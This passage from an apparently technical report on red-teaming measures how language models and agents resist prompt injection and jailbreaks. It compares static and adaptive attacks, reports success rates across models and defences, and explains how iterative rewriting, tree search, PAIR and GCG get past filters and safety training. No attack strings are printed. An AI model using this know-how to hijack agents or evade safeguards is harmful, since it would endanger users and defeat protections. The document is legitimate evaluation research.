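Without an added defence, static attacks have usually ranked models correctly by robustness. In the 12-defence study, the static template worked on GPT-5 Mini 0% of the time, on Meta SecAlign 5%, on Gemini 2.5 Pro 30% and on Llama 35%. The search broke GPT-5 Mini in 75% of scenarios, Meta SecAlign in 96% and the other two in all of them. The five undefended models in *AutoDojo* kept the same order under static and revised injections. GPT-4o-mini was the weakest and Claude Haiku 4.5 the strongest, with attack success rates of 0.3% for static injections and 1.8% for revised ones against Haiku.

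*IterInject* (2026), which also uses a language model to revise injections after each failure, tests four more models on 248 cases each. The starting injections succeeded in 1 case against GLM-5.1, 5 each against MiniMax-M2.7 and Qwen3.5-27B, and 8 against DeepSeek-V4-Flash. After revision, the totals rose to 86, 150, 162 and 237, respectively. The models with more successes at the start also had more after revision, although the starting counts are so small that this may be partly luck. Of the 635 successes, 616 came only after revision.

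The largest test of this kind contradicts the pattern. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected injections from real websites, most of them between September 2025 and September 2026, and tried them on seven agents in 1,024 tasks. If the original injection failed, one language model studied the agent's behaviour and another rewrote the injection, for up to 64 attempts in all.

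| Agent's model | Original injection | After revision | After revision, when the attacker wanted an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 90.03% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 82.13% |

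The last column covers goals that required the agent to change something, such as a file or a message, and leaves out attacks that only altered its answer to the user.

Kimi K2 obeyed the original injection in about 6 tasks and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 21, a difference too large to be due to chance. Anyone choosing between them on that basis would have picked Kimi K2, the model that the revised injections hijacked most often. Kimi K2 carried out nearly all of the attacker's tasks once the injections were revised, so its low initial count can't have been due to inability. Something about the original wording evidently didn't work on it.

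The original injections got one attempt each, while the revised ones got up to 63, so repetition explains some of the rise. It can hardly explain the change in the agents' order, since every agent faced the same limit.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was tested in both *AutoDojo* and *BrowseSafe++*. The revised injections in *AutoDojo* hijacked it 1.8% of the time, while those Chen and colleagues used in *BrowseSafe++* did so 59% of the time, even when the attacker wanted the agent to take an action. Both the tasks and the attackers differed. The optimizer in *AutoDojo* had six rounds, received only a count of successes and had to find one injection that worked for many user requests. Chen and colleagues tailored each injection to a single task and could read what the agent had done. Static and direct rankings may therefore agree partly because some direct attacks were too weak to produce results far from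 the static ones.

Reused human attacks have begun to lose their value as a test of the newest models. Kurakin and colleagues write that attacks from the Arena, where participants hijacked every model, now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Yet their swarm of agents, using its full budget of 320 queries, hijacked Gemini 4 Argon in 34 of 100 new scenarios and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 90.

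The results of under 1% and 34% come from different tests, and some of the gap probably reflects the easier goals in the new scenarios. In those scenarios the attacker wanted a harmless but irrelevant action, such as logging a blood pressure reading while the user was booking a tutor. A model may refuse a harmful instruction because of the harm, even if it would obey other instructions from the same source, so Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals. They also switched off Google's external defences. They hijacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 99 of the 100 new scenarios, but in only 6 of 80 scenarios when they left the defences on and used AgentDojo's harmful goals, a weaker attacker and 25 queries.

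### Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested two very resistant models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, with 7,826 harmful requests. In this jailbreak study the attacker is the user, so the results bear on hijacking only by analogy. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

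| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Six static disguises, such as ciphers and role-play templates | 0.17% | 0.04% |
| One persuasive rewording, without feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% |
| Tree search, which revises the request after each reply | 8.52% | 5.02% |
| Tree search, counting only attempts that the model answered | 10.13% | 9.74% |

Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 against both static disguises and tree search, so the static test ranked the two models correctly, but it was a poor guide to the size of the difference. Static disguises worked more than four times as often on Opus 4.8 as on Fable 5, and tree search worked 1.7 times as often. Among attempts that got a reply, the two models were almost equal. Fable 5 replied to 56% of the tree-search and persuasion attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8, so most of its advantage under tree search came from not replying. That may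 be enough to keep a user safe, though a model that declines more often will also decline more legitimate requests.

Franco later added Fable 5.1, a newer version. A single persuasive rewording succeeded against it 7.63% of the time, and tree search 8.75%. The three models ranked in the same order under both attacks, even though the rewording used no feedback from the target. A borrowed attack can therefore be informative if it is new and fitted to each request. However, Franco used a different attacking model against Fable 5.1, which makes this comparison less certain.

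### Why defences and whole models differ

Added defences with static success rates near zero have had direct success rates ranging from 0% for CaMeL to 89% for MELON on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between two undefended models, the one with the lower static rate has usually been harder to hijack, though *BrowseSafe++* is a serious exception. The static rate has not come close to predicting the direct rate, with or without added defences.

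A filter makes the reason fairly easy to see. Let $g(a)$ be the probability that the filter lets injection $a$ through, and $h(a)$ the probability that the model then obeys it. The injection succeeds with probability

$$s(a)=g(a)\,h(a).$$

If the filter detects the static template $a_0$, then $g(a_0)$ and $s(a_0)$ are both close to zero, no matter how easily the model would have followed it. The static score measures the filter's response to one familiar text. The model behind the filter is as vulnerable as before, and a direct attacker looks for other wording that makes the whole product large.

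The filter still has some effect, because text that passes it may be less persuasive. When *AutoDojo* gave its optimizer the reason each injection had failed and its PIGuard score, the success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The optimizer had concentrated on getting past the filter, and its injections became worse at directing the agent. This trade-off may explain why Nasr and colleagues' search broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in 71% of scenarios with PIGuard and in 100% without it.

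An undefended model has no $g$. Its static rate is $h(a_0)$, one value of the same function that the attacker tries to maximize, so a low rate is at least some evidence that the other values are low. The strength of that evidence depends on how the model came to resist $a_0$. Meta SecAlign's training cut the static rate of the underlying Llama model from 35% to 5% but the direct rate only from 100% to 96%, as one would expect if the model had learned to ignore only familiar kinds of injection. Training can therefore protect a model as narrowly as a filter does, although GPT-5 Mini's resistance was evidently broader, since the search failed on a quarter of the scenarios. Designers of defences usually know the public tests and may build against them, deliberately or not, which makes the static rate weaker evidence. Training a whole model on published attacks has the same effect.

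CaMeL and ROPE keep their low rates for a different reason. They block an action according to where its arguments came from, so rewording the injection doesn't help as long as the rules are right. That design, which anyone can inspect, is stronger evidence of their robustness than their static scores. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar defences out of their study because the attack would inevitably fail in most of their scenarios. They also noted that such defences suit only some tasks. With CaMeL, the GPT-4o-mini agent completed 26% of its ordinary tasks, down from 67%.

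A static test also can't distinguish between defences when its attack fails against all of them. The template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so its success rate was zero in all eight configurations. The search succeeded in 47% to 81% of scenarios, depending on the defence. As models improve, more of them will get the same perfect score against old attacks, and measuring the differences between them will require new attacks.

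## Holding the attacker's effort constant

How often new attacks succeed depends partly on how hard the testers try. Suppose a tester hijacks model A in 30% of scenarios after 10 attempts at each, and model B in 60% after 100. Model B may be weaker, or the tester may have given up on model A too soon. Transfer tests have an extreme version of this problem, because the attacker may work on the source model for days and try the target only once.

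Security engineers have long measured the strength of a lock or cipher by its work factor, the effort needed to break it. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models. It compares a model that complies with a harmful request on the first attempt to one that refuses nine times and complies on the tenth. If testers allow ten attempts, both models have an attack success rate of 100%, although the second took ten times as much work.

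### What counts as effort

Queries are the easiest unit to count, and they matter to an attacker whose account a company might limit or close. But one query can involve far more work than another. The attack on Gemini's fine-tuning service, for example, used 90 queries per injection, and each query scored 1,000 candidates.

Computation is a more uniform measure of effort. Ehghaghi and colleagues count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a model performs. The count doesn't depend on the hardware, and a tester can add up the work of the target, the attacking model and any model that judges the results. But outsiders can't calculate FLOPs for a closed model, because they don't know how many parameters it has.

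Measuring the attacker's effort in dollars combines queries, rented hardware and wages in one figure, and it works for both open-weight and closed models. But prices change and vary between companies, so a dollar budget is hard to reproduce a year later. Testers should therefore also publish the number of queries and tokens used.

Human time is the hardest kind of effort to measure, because an expert can do more in an hour than a beginner. The Arena's prize pool of $40,000 comes to about 15 cents per chat or $4.63 per successful attack. These figures cover only what the organizers paid, and the number of hours the participants spent is unknown.

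The value of a query also depends on what the attacker learns from it. If the attacker learns only whether an attempt succeeded, and success has probability $p$, the average information per query in bits is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

This is 1 bit when $p$ is 50%, 0.42 bits at Gemini 2.5 Pro's 8.5% success rate in the Arena, and 0.045 bits at Claude Opus 4.5's 0.5%. An attacker with such limited feedback would learn about nine times as much per query from Gemini as from Opus. This difference is a real advantage of the more resistant model, so testers shouldn't correct for it. They should correct for differences in the kind of feedback. If an attacker sees token probabilities on one model and only the final answer on the other, the comparison is unfair even if the number of queries is the same.

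### How success grows with attempts

Results for Claude Opus 4.6, whose system card appeared in February 2026, show how badly the formula for repeated independent attempts, $1-(1-p)^k$, can fail. Anthropic tested the model against adaptive attackers in several settings. VentureBeat reports that when the agent operated a computer through its screen, without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. The formula predicts

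$$1-(1-0.178)^{200}\approx 1-10^{-17},$$

which is practically 100%. The attackers could also adjust their injections as they went, which should have made later attempts more successful than the formula assumes.

As in CAISI's tests, the likely reason for the shortfall is that some scenarios were much harder than others. If scenario $i$ has success probability $p_i$ and the average over $N$ scenarios is $\bar p$, then

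$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big]\;\le\;1-(1-\bar p)^k.$$

For more than one attempt, the formula is exact only if all the scenarios are equally hard. Otherwise it overestimates the benefit of repetition. An average single-attempt success rate of 17.8% could mean that every scenario has a 17.8% success rate, so 200 attempts would break practically all of them. It could also mean that attacks always work in 17.8% of scenarios and never in the rest, so 200 attempts would break no more scenarios than one attempt does. Anything between these two cases is also possible.

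The test was probably small. Within 200 attempts, attackers broke 78.6% of scenarios without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These figures match 11/14 and 8/14, which suggests there were 14 scenarios. If so, the 95% confidence interval for the 78.6% runs from about 49% to 95%. The three scenarios that remained unbroken without safeguards were not necessarily safe. Two hundred independent failures show only, with 95% confidence, that an attempt succeeds less than 1.5% of the time.

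*Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of later Anthropic results, reports that single attack attempts against Claude Mythos Preview in computer use succeeded 0.43% of the time, about 40 times less often than against Opus 4.6. If this test also used 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, 12 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded. Those 12 successes could all have come from one scenario or from 12 different ones, so the share of scenarios broken could be anywhere from 7% to 86%.

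In the Arena, by contrast, Dziemian and colleagues found that the number of successful attacks rose almost in a straight line with the number of attempts, for every model. This is consistent with the flattening curve for Opus 4.6, because the two curves count different things. The expected number of successes in $k$ attempts at scenario $i$ is $kp_i$, which grows in proportion to $k$ however much the scenarios differ, while the number of scenarios broken at least once levels off. If attacks work 10% of the time in one scenario and never in another, 100 attempts at each will produce about 10 successes and 1,000 will produce about 100, but only the first scenario will ever break.

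The straight lines do show that participants as a group succeeded at a fairly steady rate throughout the contest. Some learned from earlier successes, but newcomers or a shift to harder scenarios may have offset this. Because the rates stayed steady, the average number of attempts per success, about 200 for Opus 4.5 and 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, doesn't depend much on when the contest ended.

### Attempt counts in developers' figures

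VentureBeat described Anthropic as the only AI developer that publishes attack success rates broken down by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. The rates for Opus 4.6 varied widely by setting. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives results from Gray Swan's latest injection benchmark at several numbers of attempts. The last column shows what the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate.

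| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | Predicted for 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

The formula again overestimates the success rate, but by much less than for Opus 4.6. The single-attempt rates are rounded, which matters most for Fable 5.1. When attacks rarely succeed, the risk grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts, and here 15 attempts succeeded 10 to 12 times as often as one. So a 0.1% success rate may not be very reassuring to someone whose agent reads every email from strangers.

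Among other companies' models, the lowest attack success rate after 15 attempts was 9.2%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1's results also varied by setting. After 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 4.1% of the time when it operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it used other tools.

Holding the number of attempts constant doesn't hold the attacker's effort constant, because the quality of the attacks may differ. The attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts was 2.0% on the previous version of Gray Swan's benchmark but 4.8% on the September version, which had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. The testing conditions had also changed slightly, since Anthropic's safety filters could now pass a request to an older model.

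That change complicates the results for Fable 5.1, because Opus 4.8 answered in 23% of runs. The change appears to have made little difference to the success rate. Attacks succeeded in 4 of the 5,471 runs that Fable 5.1 handled itself and in 1 of the 1,653 that Opus 4.8 handled. As in the earlier test, the other companies' public services may have had extra safeguards.

Anthropic now reports results only for models that were not in the competitions that supplied the benchmark's 1,804 attacks. This holds the attacker's effort constant in one respect, since nobody tailored the attacks to any of the models compared, but the benchmark still measures only resistance to attacks developed against other models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test reported.

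OpenAI's and Google's published results are hard to compare with these. In July 2026 Wallace and colleagues said that OpenAI's latest models had saturated commonly used robustness tests, meaning the tests could no longer distinguish between them. Google's figure for Gemini 4 Argon, 34 of 100 scenarios, came from teams of agents with 320 queries. It can't be compared with Fable 5.1's 1.0% after 15 borrowed attacks, because the attackers, scenarios and budgets all differ.

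### Risk as a function of computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues measured how an attacker's success grows with the computation used. They studied jailbreaks, but their method would also work for hijacking. They ran three kinds of attack on ten open-weight models, using 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public set of tests. Each attack had at most ten steps, and a language model judged the answer after every step.

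The simplest attack puts each request into a randomly chosen template, such as a role-play. The second, PAIR, uses another language model to rewrite the request based on the target's last answer. The third is GCG, the gradient-based method described earlier.

A model with $N$ parameters needs about $2NL$ operations to process $L$ tokens. Let $N_M$, $N_J$ and $N_A$ be the sizes of the target, the judge and the attacking model. The costs of one step are then

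$$c_{\text{template}}=2N_ML_{\text{gen}}+2N_JL_J,$$

$$c_{\text{PAIR}}=c_{\text{template}}+2N_AL_A,$$

$$c_{\text{GCG}}=c_{\text{template}}+131\cdot 2N_ML_{\text{opt}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{gen}}$ is the length of the target's answer, $L_J$ and $L_A$ are the lengths of text that the judge and the attacking model process, and $L_{\text{opt}}$ is the length of the request plus the added string. The 131 stands for 128 candidate strings and a gradient calculation that takes about as much computation as three more candidates.

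For a target with eight billion parameters and typical lengths, generating the target's answer takes about 4 trillion operations (4 TFLOPs), and running a judge of the same size takes about 32. A template step therefore takes about 36 TFLOPs, while a GCG step takes about 246, or seven times as many. Without the judge, the figures are 4 and 214, so the GCG step takes more than 50 times as many. Whether to count the judge is an important choice because someone who hijacks an agent to make a payment can often see whether the money arrived and doesn't need a judge.

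The published totals are lower than these formulas imply. The total for reaching 50% success with templates on the smallest model is 8.2 TFLOPs, but a single reading by the judge should take at least 29 TFLOPs. Ratios between the totals are probably more reliable than the totals themselves.

A risk-compute curve plots the share of attacks that succeed within each possible limit on the number of steps against the average computation spent. Each attack stops at its first success. The compute to 50% risk is the average computation spent at the lowest limit that lets at least half of the attacks succeed. It is infinite if fewer than half succeed within ten steps.

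The unit used to measure effort can change which attack looks strongest. On one version of Tulu 3, an open-weight model, within ten steps PAIR succeeded 75% of the time and templates 67%, so an attacker limited to ten queries would choose PAIR. But templates reached 50% risk with 40.9 TFLOPs, about half of PAIR's 79.9.

Measuring effort in computation can also make a large model look more robust than it is. On Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, GCG needed 20 times as much computation to reach 50% risk at seven billion parameters as at half a billion. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that larger models are more resistant to GCG. But by their formula, each step takes almost five times as much computation on the larger model because of its size, so the attack needed only about four times as many steps. The larger model was still more resistant, and GCG's success rate within ten steps also fell from 99%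 to 73%. For a closed model, an attacker would pay the company's price per query, which need not rise with the model's size.

The study's most useful comparison is between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version that received extra safety training through reinforcement learning.

| Attack | Success on Qwen3-4B | Success on SafeRL | Compute to 50% risk, Qwen3-4B | Compute to 50% risk, SafeRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
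| GCG | 36% | 67% | Not reached | 189.0 TFLOPs |
| PAIR | 98% | 75% | 31.3 TFLOPs | 44.8 TFLOPs |
| Templates | 86% | 83% | 21.2 TFLOPs | 24.5 TFLOPs |

A tester who used only GCG would conclude that safety training had made the model much easier to attack, and one who used only PAIR would conclude the opposite. Ehghaghi and colleagues think the training covered attacks in ordinary language but not the odd strings that GCG produces. Even with PAIR alone, the original model resisted better at low budgets and the safety-trained one resisted better at higher budgets.

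Most of the conflict disappears if the attacker can choose the method, as the definition of robustness assumes. The most successful method within ten steps works 98% of the time on the original model and 83% on SafeRL. Templates reach 50% risk with the least effort on both models, but they take 16% more effort on SafeRL. The safety training apparently helped a little, though this result depends on which attacks were available. GCG in particular could try only 1,280 candidate strings in ten steps, compared with 256,000 at its usual settings.

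The judge may also have made some attacks look more successful than they were. In one published example, PAIR kept softening a request about illegal downloads until it asked only how to share open-source software, and the judge counted the harmless answer as a success. If an attacker can change the request, the judge has to check whether the answer still serves the original goal. In agent hijacking, a program can often check this directly from the agent's actions.

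Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested whether GCG strings built on a source model transfer to Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a closed target. The strings succeeded 15% of the time. The success rate rose quickly over the first steps and then levelled off. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the ceiling to the quality of the strings and the robustness of the target, but they didn't attack Qwen3-8B directly, so the experiment can't separate these two causes.

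The paper is also inconsistent about the source model. It lists an eight-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3 when describing the experiment, but the smallest Qwen2.5 model when reporting the results. GCG succeeded 52% of the time on the Tulu model and 99% on the Qwen model, so the reader can't tell how far the attack's success rate fell when it was transferred to the target.

### A comparison that separates robustness from difference

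To find out why attacks fail to transfer, a tester needs to attack both models directly as well as run the transfer test. The tester first chooses scenarios whose ordinary tasks both models can complete, and sets one total budget per scenario. The comparison then has five parts:

1. **Rerun on the source.** Search for injections on the source, choose the best one for each scenario, and run it again on the source.
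2. **Transfer unchanged.** Run the same injections on the target.
3. **Transfer with the format adapted.** Change only details such as message markers and tool names to suit the target, without using any feedback from it.
4. **Direct attack on the target.** Search for new injections on the target at the same total cost, then rerun the best one for each scenario.
5. **The reverse.** Run the injections from the direct attack on the source, unchanged and then adapted.

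Parts 1 and 4 compare how hard the two models are to hijack. The other parts show to what extent the same injections work on both and whether format explains the failures.

The main comparison should give the attacker only the access that both models allow. If the source is open-weight and the target is closed, the attacker could use gradients on the source but not on the target, so equal effort would go into different kinds of search. A tester can also run a separate search with the source's weights and check whether the resulting injections transfer better.

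Testers should also keep the search separate from the final measurement, because a search that tries hundreds of injections will find some that worked by luck. They should choose one injection per scenario, then measure it on fresh runs. Every scenario should stay in the results, including those where the search found nothing. Calculating transfer only from attacks that worked on the source brings back the base-rate distortion that made the earlier transfer tables lopsided.

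### Counting the cost of work on the source

Attackers often don't count work on an open-weight source because it uses no queries to the target, but an equal-effort comparison has to include it. Let $C_S$ be the cost of finding an injection on the source and $C_T$ the cost of adapting it and trying it on the target. The direct attacker should then have a budget of $B=C_S+C_T$. These costs can include hardware at its rental price, queries at the company's list price and human time at an hourly wage.

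The cost of preparing an automated attacker can be spread over all the models it is used on. If preparation costs $F$ and the attacker is used on $m$ models, each model's share is $F/m$, so $5,000 spread over 50 models adds $100 to each. When the same attacker searches both of the models being compared, the share is the same for each and cancels out. If the attacker practised on only one of them, it doesn't cancel, and the tester should pay for equal practice on the other.

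If one injection works on 1,000 agents, the effort per agent is tiny, so an attacker who can reuse it will be willing to put much more effort into finding it than one who tailors an injection to a single victim. A tester should state which attacker the effort budget represents.

A second budget should count only queries to the target, because the company might notice thousands of suspicious queries that cost $100, but not $100 spent privately on the source. The direct attack may start from injections that failed to transfer, but then the cost of making them counts towards its budget.

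### When to stop

The tester should write down the stopping rules before seeing any results. Otherwise, they may give up on a model after repeated failed attacks or continue until one succeeds, and either choice would distort the comparison.

Stopping at the first success saves money but may leave the attacker with a weak or lucky injection, which will transfer badly. Spending the full budget on every scenario produces stronger injections but doesn't show how quickly the attack first succeeded. A tester can measure both speed and strength by recording the cost when an injection first succeeds in, say, four of five trial runs, then improving it until the budget runs out.

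If no attack succeeds in a scenario, the tester knows only that the effort required exceeds the budget. Averaging the effort over successful attacks would ignore these scenarios and make a resistant model look easy to attack. The budget at which attacks have succeeded in half of the scenarios is a better summary, because it doesn't require knowing the exact effort needed for the hardest ones.

The tester should also double the budget for a random sample of scenarios. If the success rate rises a lot, the original budget was too small to show where either curve levels off. The models' ranking may then change at a higher budget, as it did with PAIR on the two Qwen3 models.

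A person or program that attacks the source model first may learn something that helps against the target. To control for this, the tester can start with the source in half of the scenarios and the target in the other half, or use separate attackers with similar track records. Using at least two kinds of attacker also helps, because one kind may happen to suit one of the models.

### Intervals by scenario

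Ten runs of the same injection in the same scenario are not ten independent tests of a model. To compare direct attacks fairly, the tester should first calculate the share of successful runs in each scenario. If $y_{S,i}$ and $y_{T,i}$ are these shares for the source and target in scenario $i$, the difference is $d_i=y_{S,i}-y_{T,i}$. With $N$ scenarios, an approximate 95% interval for the average difference is

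$$\bar d\;\pm\;1.96\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt N},$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. More runs per scenario make each $d_i$ more precise, but only more scenarios show whether the result holds more widely. If several scenarios are slight variations on one another, the tester should treat them as one group.

Ehghaghi and colleagues report a 75% success rate for PAIR on SafeRL, with a margin of two percentage points. They based that margin on ten repetitions with the same 200 requests, so it doesn't account for variation between samples of requests. With a new sample of 200 requests, chance alone could move the rate by up to about six points.

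Their results also show that, on SafeRL, the template attack needed about five times as much computation to reach 50% risk in some categories of harm as in others. A comparison of two models should therefore use the same mix of scenarios for both and report the main categories separately if each has enough scenarios.

### A worked example

Suppose a tester compares an open-weight source model with two closed models, T and U, on 100 scenarios. Each search has a budget of $20 per scenario, and the tester runs each chosen injection ten times. All the numbers are invented, and each success rate is the share of successful runs, averaged over all 100 scenarios.

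| Test | Target T | Target U |
|---|---|---|
| Source's injections, rerun on the source | 60% | 60% |
| Source's injections, unchanged, on the target | 8% | 8% |
| Source's injections, adapted, on the target | 20% | 9% |
| Direct attack on the target | 55% | 12% |
| Target's injections, unchanged, on the source | 10% | 45% |
| Target's injections, adapted, on the source | 22% | 47% |

In the unchanged transfer test, the success rate falls from 60% on the source to 8% on both T and U. A tester who stopped there might report that both models are more than seven times as hard to hijack as the source.

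The direct attacks lead to different conclusions about T and U. T is almost as easy to hijack directly as the source, and attacks transfer poorly in both directions, so T is mainly different from the source rather than more robust. Adapting the format recovers 12 of the 52 percentage points lost in transfer, so format explains some of the failure but not most of it. U resists both direct and transferred attacks. Injections found by searching on U often work on the source, so a weak attacker is unlikely to explain why they fail on U.

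If the standard deviation of the differences between the source and T is 0.5, the interval for the average difference is

$$5\pm1.96\times\frac{50}{\sqrt{100}}\approx 5\pm 10$$

percentage points, or from −5 to 15. T might be slightly weaker than the source or moderately stronger. Had the tester treated the 1,000 runs on each model as independent, the interval would have been about 5 ± 4, and the tester would have wrongly concluded that T was more robust. About 400 scenarios would be needed to bring the correct margin down to five points. For U, the difference is 48 points, and with the same standard deviation the interval runs from 38 to 58.

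The three searches cost at most $6,000 in total, not counting the final runs. That is well below the Arena's $40,000 prize pool, but such cheap searches would provide little evidence about attackers who can spend thousands of dollars on one scenario.

Other patterns are possible, and some suggest a fault in the test. In the table below, "transfer" refers to attacks transferring from the source model to the target model, and "direct" compares searches with the same access and total effort.

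| Pattern of results | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Injections rarely work again on the source | The attack is too weak or unreliable, and its failure on the target shows almost nothing |
| Transfer fails unchanged but works once the format is adapted | The failure came from the format and is not evidence of robustness |
| Transfer fails in both forms, but direct attacks work equally well on both models | The models are different and about equally robust at this budget |
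| Transfer fails, but the direct attack works better on the target than on the source | The target is the weaker model, despite the failed transfer |
| Transfer fails, the direct attack works much less well on the target, and the target's injections work on the source | The target is harder to hijack at this budget |
| Transfer fails in both directions, and the direct attack rarely works on the target | The target may be robust, or the attacker may be poorly suited to it, so the tester should try another kind of attacker |
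| Transferred injections work better on the target than the direct attack's own | The direct search was poor and needs improvement before any comparison |
| The models' order changes when the budget is doubled | Neither is more robust in general, and the tester should report the order at each budget |

A low success rate under direct attack is stronger evidence of robustness if several capable attackers get it and if it stays low as their budget grows. A tester who can add only one part of the comparison to the transfer test should choose the direct attack on the target, because in the example that attack separated T from U most clearly.
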